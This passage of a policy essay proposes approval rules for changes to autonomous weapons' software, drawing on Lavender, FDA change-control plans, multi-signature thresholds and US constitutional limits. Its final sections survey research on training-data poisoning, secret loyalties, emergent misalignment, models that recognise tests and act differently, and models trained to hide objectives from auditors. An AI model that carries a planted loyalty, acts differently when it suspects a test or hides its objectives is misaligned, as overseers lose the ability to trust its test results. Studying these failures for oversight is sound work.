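Lavender's role is also disputed. Kingsley describes it as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, which is close to the army's account. But three officers told the Times that some units treated a listing in Lavender as enough to confirm that someone was a militant. The army denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

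Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when or where the Israeli army was using its digital targeting tools. It found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that Human Rights Watch believes was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology. The investigation that Transcend Media Service republished quotes him, apparently from the same talk, as saying "We rank the results and determine the threshold". If he was talking about Lavender, the army's description of it as a database leaves out an important fact, which is that the unit ranks the results and sets a threshold.

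If the army had required approval only for new model files, it could have lowered Lavender's threshold without approval. The same would be true if it had required approval only for changes to the system's stated purpose, because the aim was still to find members of Hamas. Comparing the system's behaviour before and after the change would probably have shown the difference, since the system would have marked many more people.

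The limits on how many civilians officers could risk in Gaza show why the baseline matters. The November limit of ten was half the limit ordered on 7 October but twice the five that officers could sometimes risk before the war. An official who saw only the November change would have thought he was approving a stricter rule. These limits were instructions to officers, but in an autonomous fleet the same limit could be a number in a settings file.

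### Approving a range of changes in advance

Makers of medical AI also need to retrain their products often, and the FDA has a way to avoid reviewing every new version. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to market a device. One approval can then cover both the device and its planned modifications (National Law Review), so the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

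Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. For example, a company whose software finds tumours in lung scans might have a plan that lets it retrain the software on scans from new makes of scanner, provided that each version finds at least 94 per cent of the tumours in the same 2,000 test scans. If the company later wanted the software to diagnose pneumonia, the plan would not cover that, and the ordinary rules would apply.

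Gregory Allen proposed something similar for weapons in 2022, before the Pentagon last revised Directive 3000.09. In CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, he warned that repeating the senior review after every retraining could turn an already formidable barrier into "an insurmountable one". At the time, no part of the Pentagon had attempted the review. He suggested that the reviewers approve the processes for producing new training data and testing updates, and say in advance which new features would need another review.

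This approach is useful mainly because officials set the limits and tests before anyone wants a particular change. An engineer in a hurry then can't choose a test because her update passes it. For the border drones, a plan could allow retraining on new pictures of armoured vehicles, provided that, in a fixed set of recordings, the new version attacks no more civilian vehicles than the April version did.

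Some of the medical system's strengths would be missing from a military version. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, while the people who write and approve a weapon's change plan may have the same boss. Enemy soldiers, unlike tumours, disguise themselves to fool the software, so a weapon's plan would either go out of date quickly or have to be very broad. A broad plan is dangerous because if it allowed any threshold between 60 and 95, officers could lower the threshold on a slow day, as B. describes, and remain within the approval. A weapon's plan should therefore have narrow limits and an expiry date, and should never cover changes to whose orders the weapon follows.

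### Three levels for one fleet

The border drones could have three levels of change approval. The examples and margins below are hypothetical.

| Level | Example | Which edits belong here | What the ministry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correcting a camera that misreads cold engines | Edits within the change plan that barely affect what the drones attack | An engineer and an independent tester sign, and all signatories can see the record |
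| 2 | Adding lorries to the target list | Other edits to what, where or how readily the drones attack | The signatories of the April version decide, after new tests and a legal review |
| 3 | Telling the drones to presume that the commander-in-chief's orders are lawful | Any edit to whose orders prevail, to use at home or to the approval rules themselves | The widest group of signatories decides |

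A sensor fix is usually harmless, but it could have the same effect as lowering the threshold. If the fix raises the software's confidence scores, so that a vehicle that used to score 80 now scores 90, the drones will attack vehicles they used to spare, even though the threshold hasn't changed. To catch this, a tester could run the April version and the new one on the same 10,000 recorded sightings and count those that only the new version would attack. With an agreed margin of 20, a fix that added 12 such attacks would stay at level 1, and one that added 300 would move to level 2. Comparing only the total number of attacks would miss a fix that dropped 200 good targets and added 200 bad ones.

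Adding lorries is a more serious change, even if the reason for it is excellent. The enemy may be moving shells in lorries, but farmers use them too, and the danger to farmers depends on the road and the time of year. The signatories would have to weigh this under current conditions, so a change plan written months earlier would be a poor way to decide.

The edit about the commander-in-chief might not change the results for any of the 10,000 sightings, so the ministry has to classify it by subject. Rules about domestic use also belong at this level, but the ministry can't ban such use outright, since a country under invasion needs to defend its own territory.

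Whoever proposes an edit should not choose its level. Any signatory should be able to move an edit up a level, but moving one down should require the agreement of the group that would otherwise have to approve it. If 280 of the year's 300 edits stayed at level 1, the eight senior signatories would each spend 40 hours studying the other 20, instead of 600 hours studying all 300.

### Loosening and tightening

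It seems natural to require fewer signatures to tighten a limit than to loosen it. If the drones started hitting buses, a duty officer should be able to raise the threshold or ground the fleet within minutes. Strictly defined, a change tightens the limits on a weapon if the new version would make only attacks that the old one would also have made. Raising the threshold, shrinking the zone and removing a target class all meet this definition. Retraining rarely does, because it tends to replace some mistakes with others.

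However, some stricter rules could help a coup, such as the one that would ground drones during a dispute between branches of government. Selective limits are especially dangerous because whoever sets them can decide who gets to use the weapons, as SpaceX did when it exempted Ukrainian brigades from its speed limit.

The ministry could let a single officer tighten a limit if the change applied equally to the whole fleet, did not depend on who was giving orders, and lapsed after a few days. Grounding every drone could still help a plotter if loyal troops needed the drones, so the other signatories should learn of any such change at once and be able to reverse it.

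Reversing it should be easy, because the fleet would only be returning to a version that the signatories had already approved. RAPS reported that the FDA's draft took a similar approach to software changes that only returned a device to its most recently cleared specifications. The limit to the most recent version matters because an older one might contain permissions that the signatories have since withdrawn.

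### Changes that cannot wait

In wartime, even a good approval process may be too slow. If the enemy introduces new camouflage, waiting two days for signatures may get soldiers killed. The Israeli order of 7 October came about seven hours after the attack began, and a senior officer told the Times that the leadership believed the country faced an existential threat. Commanders in that position would probably ignore a process that took a week.

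The ministry could let two signatories on duty immediately approve an emergency change at level 2. All the other signatories would be told at once, and the change would lapse after 72 hours unless the full group confirmed it, which it could do for up to 30 days at a time. When the change lapsed, the drones would go back to the last fully approved version.

Like a waiver under Directive 3000.09, the order of 7 October seems to have had no time limit, since Kingsley mentions none. The looser rule stayed in force until the Israeli leadership decided to tighten it, about four weeks later. If the order had expired after 72 hours, anyone who wanted to keep the rule would have had to defend it on 10 October. Given the mood at the time, the full group might well have confirmed it, but would have had to consider it again in November, after a month of casualties.

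A leader with two friendly signatories could try to avoid seeking the full group's approval by reissuing the same emergency change every 72 hours. The ministry could prevent this by barring a lapsed change from the emergency route for 90 days. The leader might then lower the threshold to 74 instead of 75 and call it a new emergency. Comparing each change with the last fully approved version would show that both edits loosen the same limit.

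He could also loosen the threshold one week, the zone the next and the target list after that. A cap of 12 emergency days in any 90, counted across all the fleet's limits, would limit him to about 50 days a year. In a real war he might use up the 12 days quickly, but by then the full group would have had time to meet.

These rules would not stop a leader who could pressure the full group into confirming whatever he wanted. A 72-hour limit would also do little to stop a coup that was over in one night. Level 3 changes, including changes to the emergency rules, should therefore have no emergency route.

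During an invasion, though, a force may need to use its drones at home without delay. The full group could approve a plan for this in peacetime, perhaps limited to strikes on armoured vehicles within 50 kilometres of the border. A plotter who invented an invasion still couldn't use the plan to send the drones to a distant capital. South Korea would find such a limit harder to set, because Seoul is only about 50 kilometres from the border with the North.

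## Who should sign, and how many

A leader who can pressure every signatory can get any change approved, however short its time limit. The ministry therefore has to choose its signatories at least as carefully as it sets their number. A good signatory is independent of the person who would gain from the change, understands what the change does, answers quickly and has security clearance. No obvious candidate meets all four conditions.

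### Seven candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements and would differ between countries.

| Candidate | Independence from whoever would gain | Understanding of the change | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational commander | Low; often wants the change | Good on field effects, weak on software | Minutes | Good |
| Defence minister | Low; may be the one who gains | Depends on advisers | Hours | Full |
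| Military lawyers | Moderate; the ministry controls their careers | Good on law, weak on software | Days | Good |
| Independent test office | Moderate; the ministry controls its budget | Best | Days to weeks | Good |
| Legislators from several parties | High, if the opposition has a seat | Weak without expert staff | Days to weeks | Patchy |
| Judges | Very high where they have secure tenure | Good on law, weak on software | Hours if on call, otherwise weeks | Patchy |
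| Outside auditor | High, if the ministry neither picks nor pays it | Good | Days to weeks | Needs clearances |

The commander of the border drones probably knows better than anyone whether the enemy is moving shells in lorries this week. But he is usually the person asking for the change, and if he could also approve it, he would control both the drones' orders and the rules they apply to those orders. It would be better if he proposed changes and a commander from another force signed them.

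Officers sometimes refuse a leader's orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that some South Korean commanders did so during the 2024 constitutional crisis, which probably prevented something worse. But a leader who expects refusals can replace the officers beforehand. Field (2026) reports in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some American lawmakers see recent firings of top military leaders as politically motivated.

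A defence minister should have to sign major changes because somebody has to answer for them in public, and a minister who has signed can't later claim ignorance. But in the scenarios that worry coup researchers, the minister is often the plotter or someone the plotter appointed, so the minister's signature should never be enough on its own.

A military lawyer would immediately see the problem with an edit telling drones to presume that the commander-in-chief's orders are lawful, but a tester might approve it because the drones still hit the right targets. If the change were a retrained recognition model, the lawyer would have little to say about the new weights, while the tester could run the old and new versions and compare them.

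Of the possible signers inside the ministry, only the test office can check a change without relying on someone else's description of it. But a leader who dislikes its findings can cut its funding. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The proposed duty also concerns reliability, so a drone that reliably obeyed the wrong person might satisfy it.

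Opposition legislators have the strongest motive to refuse a change that would help a leader stay in power. But Forethought observes that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee military AI. It suggests placing technical experts in legislatures and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress on technical questions.

Legislators might also hold up a good change for unrelated reasons. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, Senate Democrats voted in July 2026 against starting debate on the annual defence bill. Their leader cited military action involving Iran and the overall level of spending. A party willing to stall an entire defence bill could well stall an update to a target list, so legislators should probably sign only the most serious changes.

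Judges with secure tenure have little to fear from the executive. They could decide whether a rule is lawful but not whether a recognition model is accurate. The closest American example is the secret court that approves surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Forethought would like software to automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to a court like this or to congressional committees.

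An outside auditor could combine a tester's skills with some of a judge's independence, but only if somebody other than the ministry chose and paid it. Secrecy also gives the executive power over auditors. In the United States, an auditor's staff need security clearances, which the executive can take away. Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, although the executive still decides much of what they see. The company that supplies the model could also sign, except on its own updates.

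### Which of Forethought's proposals cover rules

Forethought suggests two ways to stop one person from commanding too many autonomous weapons. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general would have to command the weapons through them. Or a large group of weapons could act together, but only on orders that several people had approved. Larger changes in strategic objectives would need more approvers. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders.

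These safeguards apply to orders. Under them, eight officials might have to agree before 3,000 drones could fly to the capital. But if an engineer edited the software so that it no longer classified the flight as a large operation, the drones could fly without the officials' approval.

A change of strategic objective can be either an order or a rule change. A commander can order drones to stop guarding the border and put down unrest in the capital, or an engineer can write the same instruction into the drones' standing rules, where it will stay in force until somebody removes it. The ministry should require at least as many signatures for the rule change as for the order, or plotters will change the rules instead.

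Forethought mostly proposes that more people should see the rules. It wants AI projects to share the full model specification of a military system with many of their own employees, officials in the executive, legislators and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes. The legislators should include several from every major party. The public would get a redacted version, and independent auditors would have enough access to check that the shared information was accurate and the redactions were justified.

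If these people received every version of the specification, not just the first, changing it secretly would be much harder. They could ask questions, hold hearings or alert the press, but they would have no power to stop a change.

Forethought's closest proposal to change approval concerns research inside AI companies. It suggests that developers could train models to refuse risky research, such as work on a model without guardrails, unless several named people had signed off. Projects that used a lot of computing power could need more signatures. In a later list of policy ideas, Forethought also recommends "multi-party authorization schemes" for autonomous weapons, but doesn't specify whether they should cover orders, updates or both.

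### Three of five, or all five

Under threshold approval, a change takes effect only if m of n named signatories agree. Suppose five signatories consider a harmful change, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving it because of a bribe, a threat or sympathy with the plotter. Assume for now that these chances are independent, so one signatory's corruption doesn't make another's more likely.

With only one signatory, the harmful change gets through 10 per cent of the time. If three of five must agree, it gets through when three, four or all five are corrupt. The probability of that is (10 × 0.1³ × 0.9²) + (5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9) + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent. If all five must agree, the probability is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent.

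Requiring all five to sign looks far safer, but it lets a single absence block a change. If each signatory is also unavailable 10 per cent of the time, all five can sign only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the time, so a good change would be blocked on about 41 per cent of occasions.

| Signatures needed from five people | Harmful change approved | Good change blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
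| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The two columns mirror each other only because the example uses 10 per cent for both corruption and absence. Requiring four of five signatures seems reasonable for a serious change. It lets through about one harmful change in 2,000 and delays about one good change in twelve.

Deputies would make the strictest rule more practical. If each of the five had a deputy who was also absent 10 per cent of the time, a seat would be empty only 1 per cent of the time, and a rule requiring all five would block about 5 per cent of good changes. But the plotter could approach either person in each seat, so the chance that a seat was corrupt would rise to 19 per cent. The chance that all five seats were corrupt would rise from 0.001 to about 0.025 per cent, which is still only about one in 4,000.

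Nobody knows how likely an official is to sign a harmful change, and it surely varies with the official and the change. Five honest signatories can also all approve a harmful change if they rely on the same misleading test report, so the plotter doesn't have to corrupt any of them. At least one signatory therefore needs evidence that didn't come from the person proposing the change.

### Five officials with one boss

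The low figures for corruption depend on the five people failing independently. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a leader wants the harmful change and can dismiss or frighten anyone who refuses to sign. The other 95 per cent of the time, the signatories behave as before. The harmful change then gets through about 5.8 per cent of the time if three must sign, and 5.0 per cent if all five must sign. The two extra signatures made approval more than 800 times less likely when the signatories were independent, but they make little difference here because one leader can override all five.

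The risk is much lower if the leader has no power over some of the signatories. If two of the five are outsiders and four must sign, the leader has to win over at least one outsider. With a 10 per cent chance of winning over each, as in the example, the chance of getting at least one is 19 per cent. The total risk falls to about 1 per cent.

The eight senior signatories for the border drones could be split evenly between insiders and outsiders. The insiders would be the minister's deputy, a commander from another force, a military lawyer and the head of the test office. The outsiders would be two auditors chosen by parliament, a university scientist and an engineer from the supplier. If six of the eight had to sign, a leader who controlled all four insiders would still need two outsiders. On the same assumptions, a harmful change would get through about 0.3 per cent of the time, and absences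 would block about 4 per cent of good changes. A legislator from each main party and a judge could join the eight for level 3 changes, such as changing whose orders take priority.

The ministry could judge whether signatories are independent by listing who can dismiss, promote or prosecute each of them, cut their budget or withdraw their clearance. If the same person holds all of these powers over two signatories, their signatures should count as one.

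A Supreme Court decision in June 2026 made independent signatories harder to arrange in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court voted six to three to strike down a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The president probably no longer needs such a reason to dismiss members of most commissions that use executive power. A commission that decided what went into the army's weapons would almost certainly use executive power.

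The Supreme Court upheld similar protection from dismissal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new weapons board would lack. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Chief Justice John Roberts cited the Fed and the ordinary federal courts as examples of offices without executive power. Judges are therefore among the few possible American signers whom a president can't dismiss.

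Congress might still be able to make dismissals less useful. The Congressional Research Service says Congress's remaining options include quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members, and rules that require more than a simple majority. Suppose a five-member commission, with three members from the president's party and two from the other, needs four members present and four votes to approve a change. If the president dismisses the two who object, the remaining three can't approve anything until the Senate confirms a replacement.

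If empty seats stopped the commission from acting, the drones would keep their approved rules, whereas most commissions do harm when they can't act. The president would gain only a delay, provided the law also barred temporary appointments. But a friendly Senate could quickly confirm two obedient replacements, and nobody could approve a correction to the rules while the seats were empty.

### What the US constitution allows

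The US Constitution prevents Congress from giving legislators a simple vote on software updates. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let either chamber of Congress alone overturn a decision to let a deportable immigrant stay, as the House had done to Jagdish Chadha. The Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure in both chambers and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

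Congress therefore can't give one chamber, or one of its committees, a veto over a change to a drone's rules. Giving individual legislators seats among the approvers would probably fail in court too. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a board of members of Congress that could veto decisions of the authority running Washington's airports. Other countries may have more freedom. Germany's parliament, for example, already has to approve armed missions abroad.

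An auditor who works for Congress faces a similar limit. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes the June ruling as saying that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". The Government Accountability Office could probably study and report on every update, and Forethought wants to give it more capacity for such audits, but requiring its signature on every update would probably be unconstitutional. A court's role would be easier to defend if it ruled on a warrant or a lawsuit than if it had a general duty to approve software, because the Constitution limits federal judges to deciding cases.

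The president could also object that the Constitution makes him commander-in-chief. Deeks and Waxman (2023), in *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?*, set out the likely arguments over a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons, and expect similar disputes over other military AI. They quote an opinion on a 1996 bill in which the Justice Department held that the president alone chooses who exercises operational and tactical command. On this view, he could probably choose a machine to exercise that command. A president's lawyers might claim that he also decides what rules the machine follows.

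Deeks and Waxman think people often overstate the president's exclusive power over tactics, but that the limits of Congress's power are unclear because Congress has seldom tried to use it. They found only one law restricting how a president could use an existing weapon. It covered anti-personnel mines, and Congress repealed it before it affected how the armed forces used them.

The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for the "land and naval Forces". In *The Land and Naval Forces Clause*, Rudesill (2018) argues that this power covers military operations as well as internal matters such as military justice, but that it depends on Congress using it. A rule about whose orders a drone obeys resembles the military law that requires soldiers to obey lawful orders, so Congress would probably have its strongest claim to authority over level 3 changes. Its claim would be weaker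 if it tried to control a drone's confidence threshold during a battle, which looks much more like tactics.

Congress could ban some changes by law. For instance, it could forbid anyone to make a weapon that puts one person's orders above the law. The president would have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to vote to override his veto. A president who signed could still announce that he would apply the ban only as far as his powers as commander-in-chief allowed. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft bill would write the Pentagon's existing senior review into law, so a president could no longer abolish it alone.

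According to Brookings' *Regulating the use of artificial intelligence (AI) on the battlefield*, Deeks considers control over spending the strongest source of Congress's authority over military AI. She and Waxman think a ban on funding the development of an autonomous launch system would be easier to defend than a ban on funding its use. By the same reasoning, Congress would do better to refuse to fund drones that lack a multi-signature lock on updates than to cut off funds for a particular update during a war.

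Congress could also forbid any level 3 change until the Pentagon's test director and general counsel had each certified in writing that the new version didn't favour one person's orders over the law. It has made troop withdrawals from South Korea and transfers of prisoners from Guantanamo depend on a similar certificate from the defence secretary. The test director and general counsel both work for the president, but they would have signed a specific claim that investigators could later check.

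A notice-and-wait rule would give Congress time to react before a change took effect. The government normally has to notify Congress of a major arms sale 30 days before it can go ahead, or 15 days for close allies. Congress can then try to pass a law stopping the sale, but the president can veto it, as Trump did in 2019 over sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A waiting period would therefore rarely let Congress block a change, but unlike the existing reports on autonomous weapons, it would inform legislators while the old rules were still in force. They could use the time to question officials, go to court or threaten next year's budget.

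An older precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission that the president could direct to transfer them to the military. Congress might likewise let only a civilian agency release updates to armed drones. The president could still order a release, and since June could probably dismiss the agency's heads, but a plotter inside the Pentagon would need help from outside it.

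### When a correction needs signatures

Each extra signatory may delay a correction that soldiers need. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a House provision to get AI to soldiers faster by speeding up the security authorisation and deployment of models on the Pentagon's AI platforms. Signatories may also be too cautious, because people are more likely to blame an official for a change he approved than for one he delayed.

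Someone could also block a correction on purpose. If m of n people must sign, any n − m + 1 of them can stop a change by refusing. For example, an enemy who wanted the drones to keep mistaking decoys for tanks would need to recruit two signatories under a four-of-five rule, but only one under a five-of-five rule.

Most fixes would never reach the senior signatories. If 20 changes a year reached them, the absences in the example would delay one or two under a four-of-five rule and about eight under a five-of-five rule. Two signatories on duty could temporarily approve an urgent change, and a single officer could ground a fleet that had become dangerous.

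The ministry should also set a deadline for signing and require written reasons from anyone who refuses. If a signatory misses the deadline, the decision should pass to a deputy. If silence counted as consent, a plotter could get an edit approved by submitting it while signatories were away on holiday.

The ministry might still have to ground the drones, leaving part of the border less well defended, if the approved version had a serious fault that only a level 3 change could fix. This should be rare, because adapting to new enemy camouflage, for example, seldom requires changing whose orders a drone should obey. Forethought concedes that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption, and writes that protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. It therefore prefers safeguards that don't significantly weaken a country's capabilities. Requiring approval for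 changes could meet that standard if the ministry kept the list of level 3 subjects short.

### If the approvers want power

A group that controls the rules built into an army's machines might use that control to take over. Forethought has the same worry about a committee that interprets the law for AI systems, and compares the committee to a supreme court. If a country's supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of parliament and government, the army probably wouldn't support it, but machines trained to defer completely to the judges would. Forethought thinks it might be better for AI to predict what the committee would say if its members were sane and acting in good faith, though it admits that this is less well defined.

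Signatories have much less power if they can only accept or refuse changes that other people propose. If six of eight signatories must approve each update to the hypothetical force of 10,000 drones, a corrupt update would need nine people, made up of six signatories and the three people who write, sign and send out updates. If the signatories could also write and send updates, six of them could make a corrupt update alone. The ministry should therefore bar signatories from drafting updates, installing them or commanding the weapons.

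A leader might also take over the approving body slowly, by filling its seats. If five members served five-year terms and one seat came free each year, a leader who needed four votes would have to wait four years, perhaps past the next election. Letting different institutions fill the seats would make a takeover harder still.

In the United States, an opposition leader probably couldn't appoint a member with executive power. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can let courts appoint some lower-ranking officials, so a court could perhaps choose the auditor. The June ruling left open whether the president could directly dismiss an official appointed that way.

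Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose giving certain bodies a veto over the military use of AI research, and concede that hostile actors might capture those bodies. They would limit each veto to risks defined in advance, allow appeals and protect the people who use it from retaliation. These safeguards would suit change approval too, but if appeals went to the defence minister, he could overturn any refusal he disliked. An appeal against a level 2 refusal could instead go to the wider group that decides level 3 changes.

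## Checking what a changed model will do

An opposition legislator has strong reason to block an update that would help a leader seize power, but she may approve it if she can't tell what it does. She can check it in three ways, though each can miss a dangerous change. She can read the new text, data or code that went into it. She can ask testers to compare the changed model's behaviour with the old one's. She can also ask specialists to examine the model's weights and the signals that pass through it as it runs.

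### Reading the change

Changes to text and settings are the easiest to read. If someone adds a sentence telling the border drones to presume the commander-in-chief's orders are lawful, anyone who compares the old and new instructions will see it within seconds. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance and public scrutiny might deal with a loyalty that a developer writes into a model specification, but that hidden loyalties need technical detection.

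Reviewers can't check a trained model line by line as they can ordinary code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that developers of conventional software write explicit instructions, while an AI model learns its behaviour from huge amounts of data. A security tool that flags suspicious lines of code can't find a behaviour that someone planted in a model, because no line of code contains it.

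The training data may contain signs of tampering, if somebody kept all of it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If an update used ten million documents, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have only a 22 per cent chance of seeing any of the 250, and might not recognise it. Software can screen all ten million. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* found that screening could pick out planted examples even when they were rare, though less precisely, and that audits that only questioned the finished model seldom detected its loyalty to one politician.

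Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data. The companies could filter out planted data before training and use the record to guide later audits. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies audited their models but did not yet keep such a record.

### Narrow changes with broad effects

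Even someone who read every training document could misjudge how the model will behave. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure computer code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated questions, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds that the same code had little effect when the training data presented it as serving an educational purpose. A reviewer who looked only at the code would have thought the two datasets were the same.

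The effect varies widely between models. Kaplan cites a follow-up by Dickson, who fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found that they gave misaligned answers 0.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when he asked for answers in a structured data format. The insecure code had little effect on Qwen 2.5 models, but in another study bad medical advice made one of them misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions.

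A 0.68 per cent rate of misaligned answers is easy to miss. A tester who asked a model with that rate 100 questions would see no misaligned answers about half the time. But a military assistant with the same rate would give about 680 misaligned answers a day if it answered 100,000 questions.

Kaplan cites work by Qi and colleagues, who found that even fine-tuning on entirely benign data can erode a model's safety training. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that learned to cheat on routine coding tasks went on to sabotage work in other tests. But EdgeRunner AI's military fine-tuning barely changed how often its model refused, so broad side effects are not inevitable.

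The stated purpose of a change therefore doesn't limit its effects. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on supply paperwork and also uses it to interpret orders, testers should check how it responds to unlawful orders as well as how it handles paperwork. All this evidence comes from language models. A drone's image-recognition model is more likely to fail by mistaking a farm trailer for a tank, so testers can concentrate on whether it identifies objects correctly. But many military systems will probably combine both kinds of model, and updates to the language model in those systems will need much broader tests.

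### Comparing the old model with the new

Kaplan borrowed his method from laboratories that calibrate their scales. He fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice and varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful from none to all. He then tested whether the models would seek more resources or access than their task needed, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. He wrote 30 questions for each of the first two tests, with six wordings of each question, and used 35 harmful requests for the third.

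He also compared each model with itself, because models answer differently each time and an unchanged one can appear to have changed. The harmful advice increased the models' self-interest and their willingness to help with harmful requests much more than correct advice did. A single average across all the subjects would not have shown this.

The Qwen model can reason step by step before it answers. When it did, its answers hardly changed until 90 per cent of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Both models are small and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, so larger models may behave differently. But operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. In a military system, a seemingly harmless level 1 change to speed up the model could bring out behaviour that no earlier test had shown. The testers should therefore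 run every comparison both with reasoning on and with it off.

Suppose the testers give the old and new versions the same 200 unlawful orders, and the old version refuses 196 while the new one refuses 188. The new version obeys ten orders that the old one refused, and refuses two that the old one obeyed. If the update had made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That is decent evidence of a real change, provided the 200 orders are not just rewordings of a few. The signatories should also read the ten cases, because obeying one order to fire on a crowd matters more than obeying nine to photograph a car park.

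Even if the new version refused all 300 unlawful orders in a test, it might still obey as many as 1 per cent of similar orders. A report to the signatories should include the largest failure rate the test could have missed.

The ministry should repeat the comparison on a schedule, even when nobody has announced a change. Kaplan mentions a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A supplier can change a model in its own cloud without renaming it, and regular tests might be the only way the ministry would find out.

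### When a model can tell that it is a test

A military AI model could pass every test and still behave differently in service, either because someone planted that behaviour or because it arose in training. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to a familiar problem in computer security, malware that does nothing in a researcher's test environment and activates on a real target.

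Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each family of closed commercial models the newest did best.

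That experiment measured what models can do when asked. They mention a possible test less often when no one asks. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned one in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one alignment test. The share in which it recognised the test may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

*SayDo* (November 2026) tested language models that controlled simulated robots in hazardous tasks, a setting closer to weapons use than that of most of this research. Among episodes where their reasoning was visible, the models suspected a test in 19 per cent of those where they answered a single prompt and 6 per cent of those where they acted step by step. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. But suspicion did not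 always make a model more careful. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

The wider evidence is mixed on how much thinking about being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar edits had at most small effects on open models' answers. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* notes that when OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, covert behaviour fell but the models also became more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests.

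Although failing a test is still strong evidence that something is wrong with a model, passing one is rather weak evidence that nothing is. Passing is especially weak evidence in tests for coups, because an order to arrest members of parliament is so unusual that a capable model would probably suspect a test. Testers could make the test less obvious by starting from records of real exercises and changing only the order. Kaplan also cites researchers who adjusted a model's internal signals during a test so that it behaved as it did with real users, but this requires access to the model's internals.

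Sometimes tests can't establish what a changed model will do. Kaplan reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A ministry should let its auditors decline to give an opinion too, and should treat the lack of one as a reason not to approve the change.

### Auditing for hidden behaviour

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Unlike a fixed test, it lets investigators follow up on whatever looks odd. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and his colleagues trained a model to earn high scores in ways its trainers had not intended, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

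*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman write in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation that auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and that the team that could only send it questions failed. One technique from the experiment has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned to withhold as an assistant.

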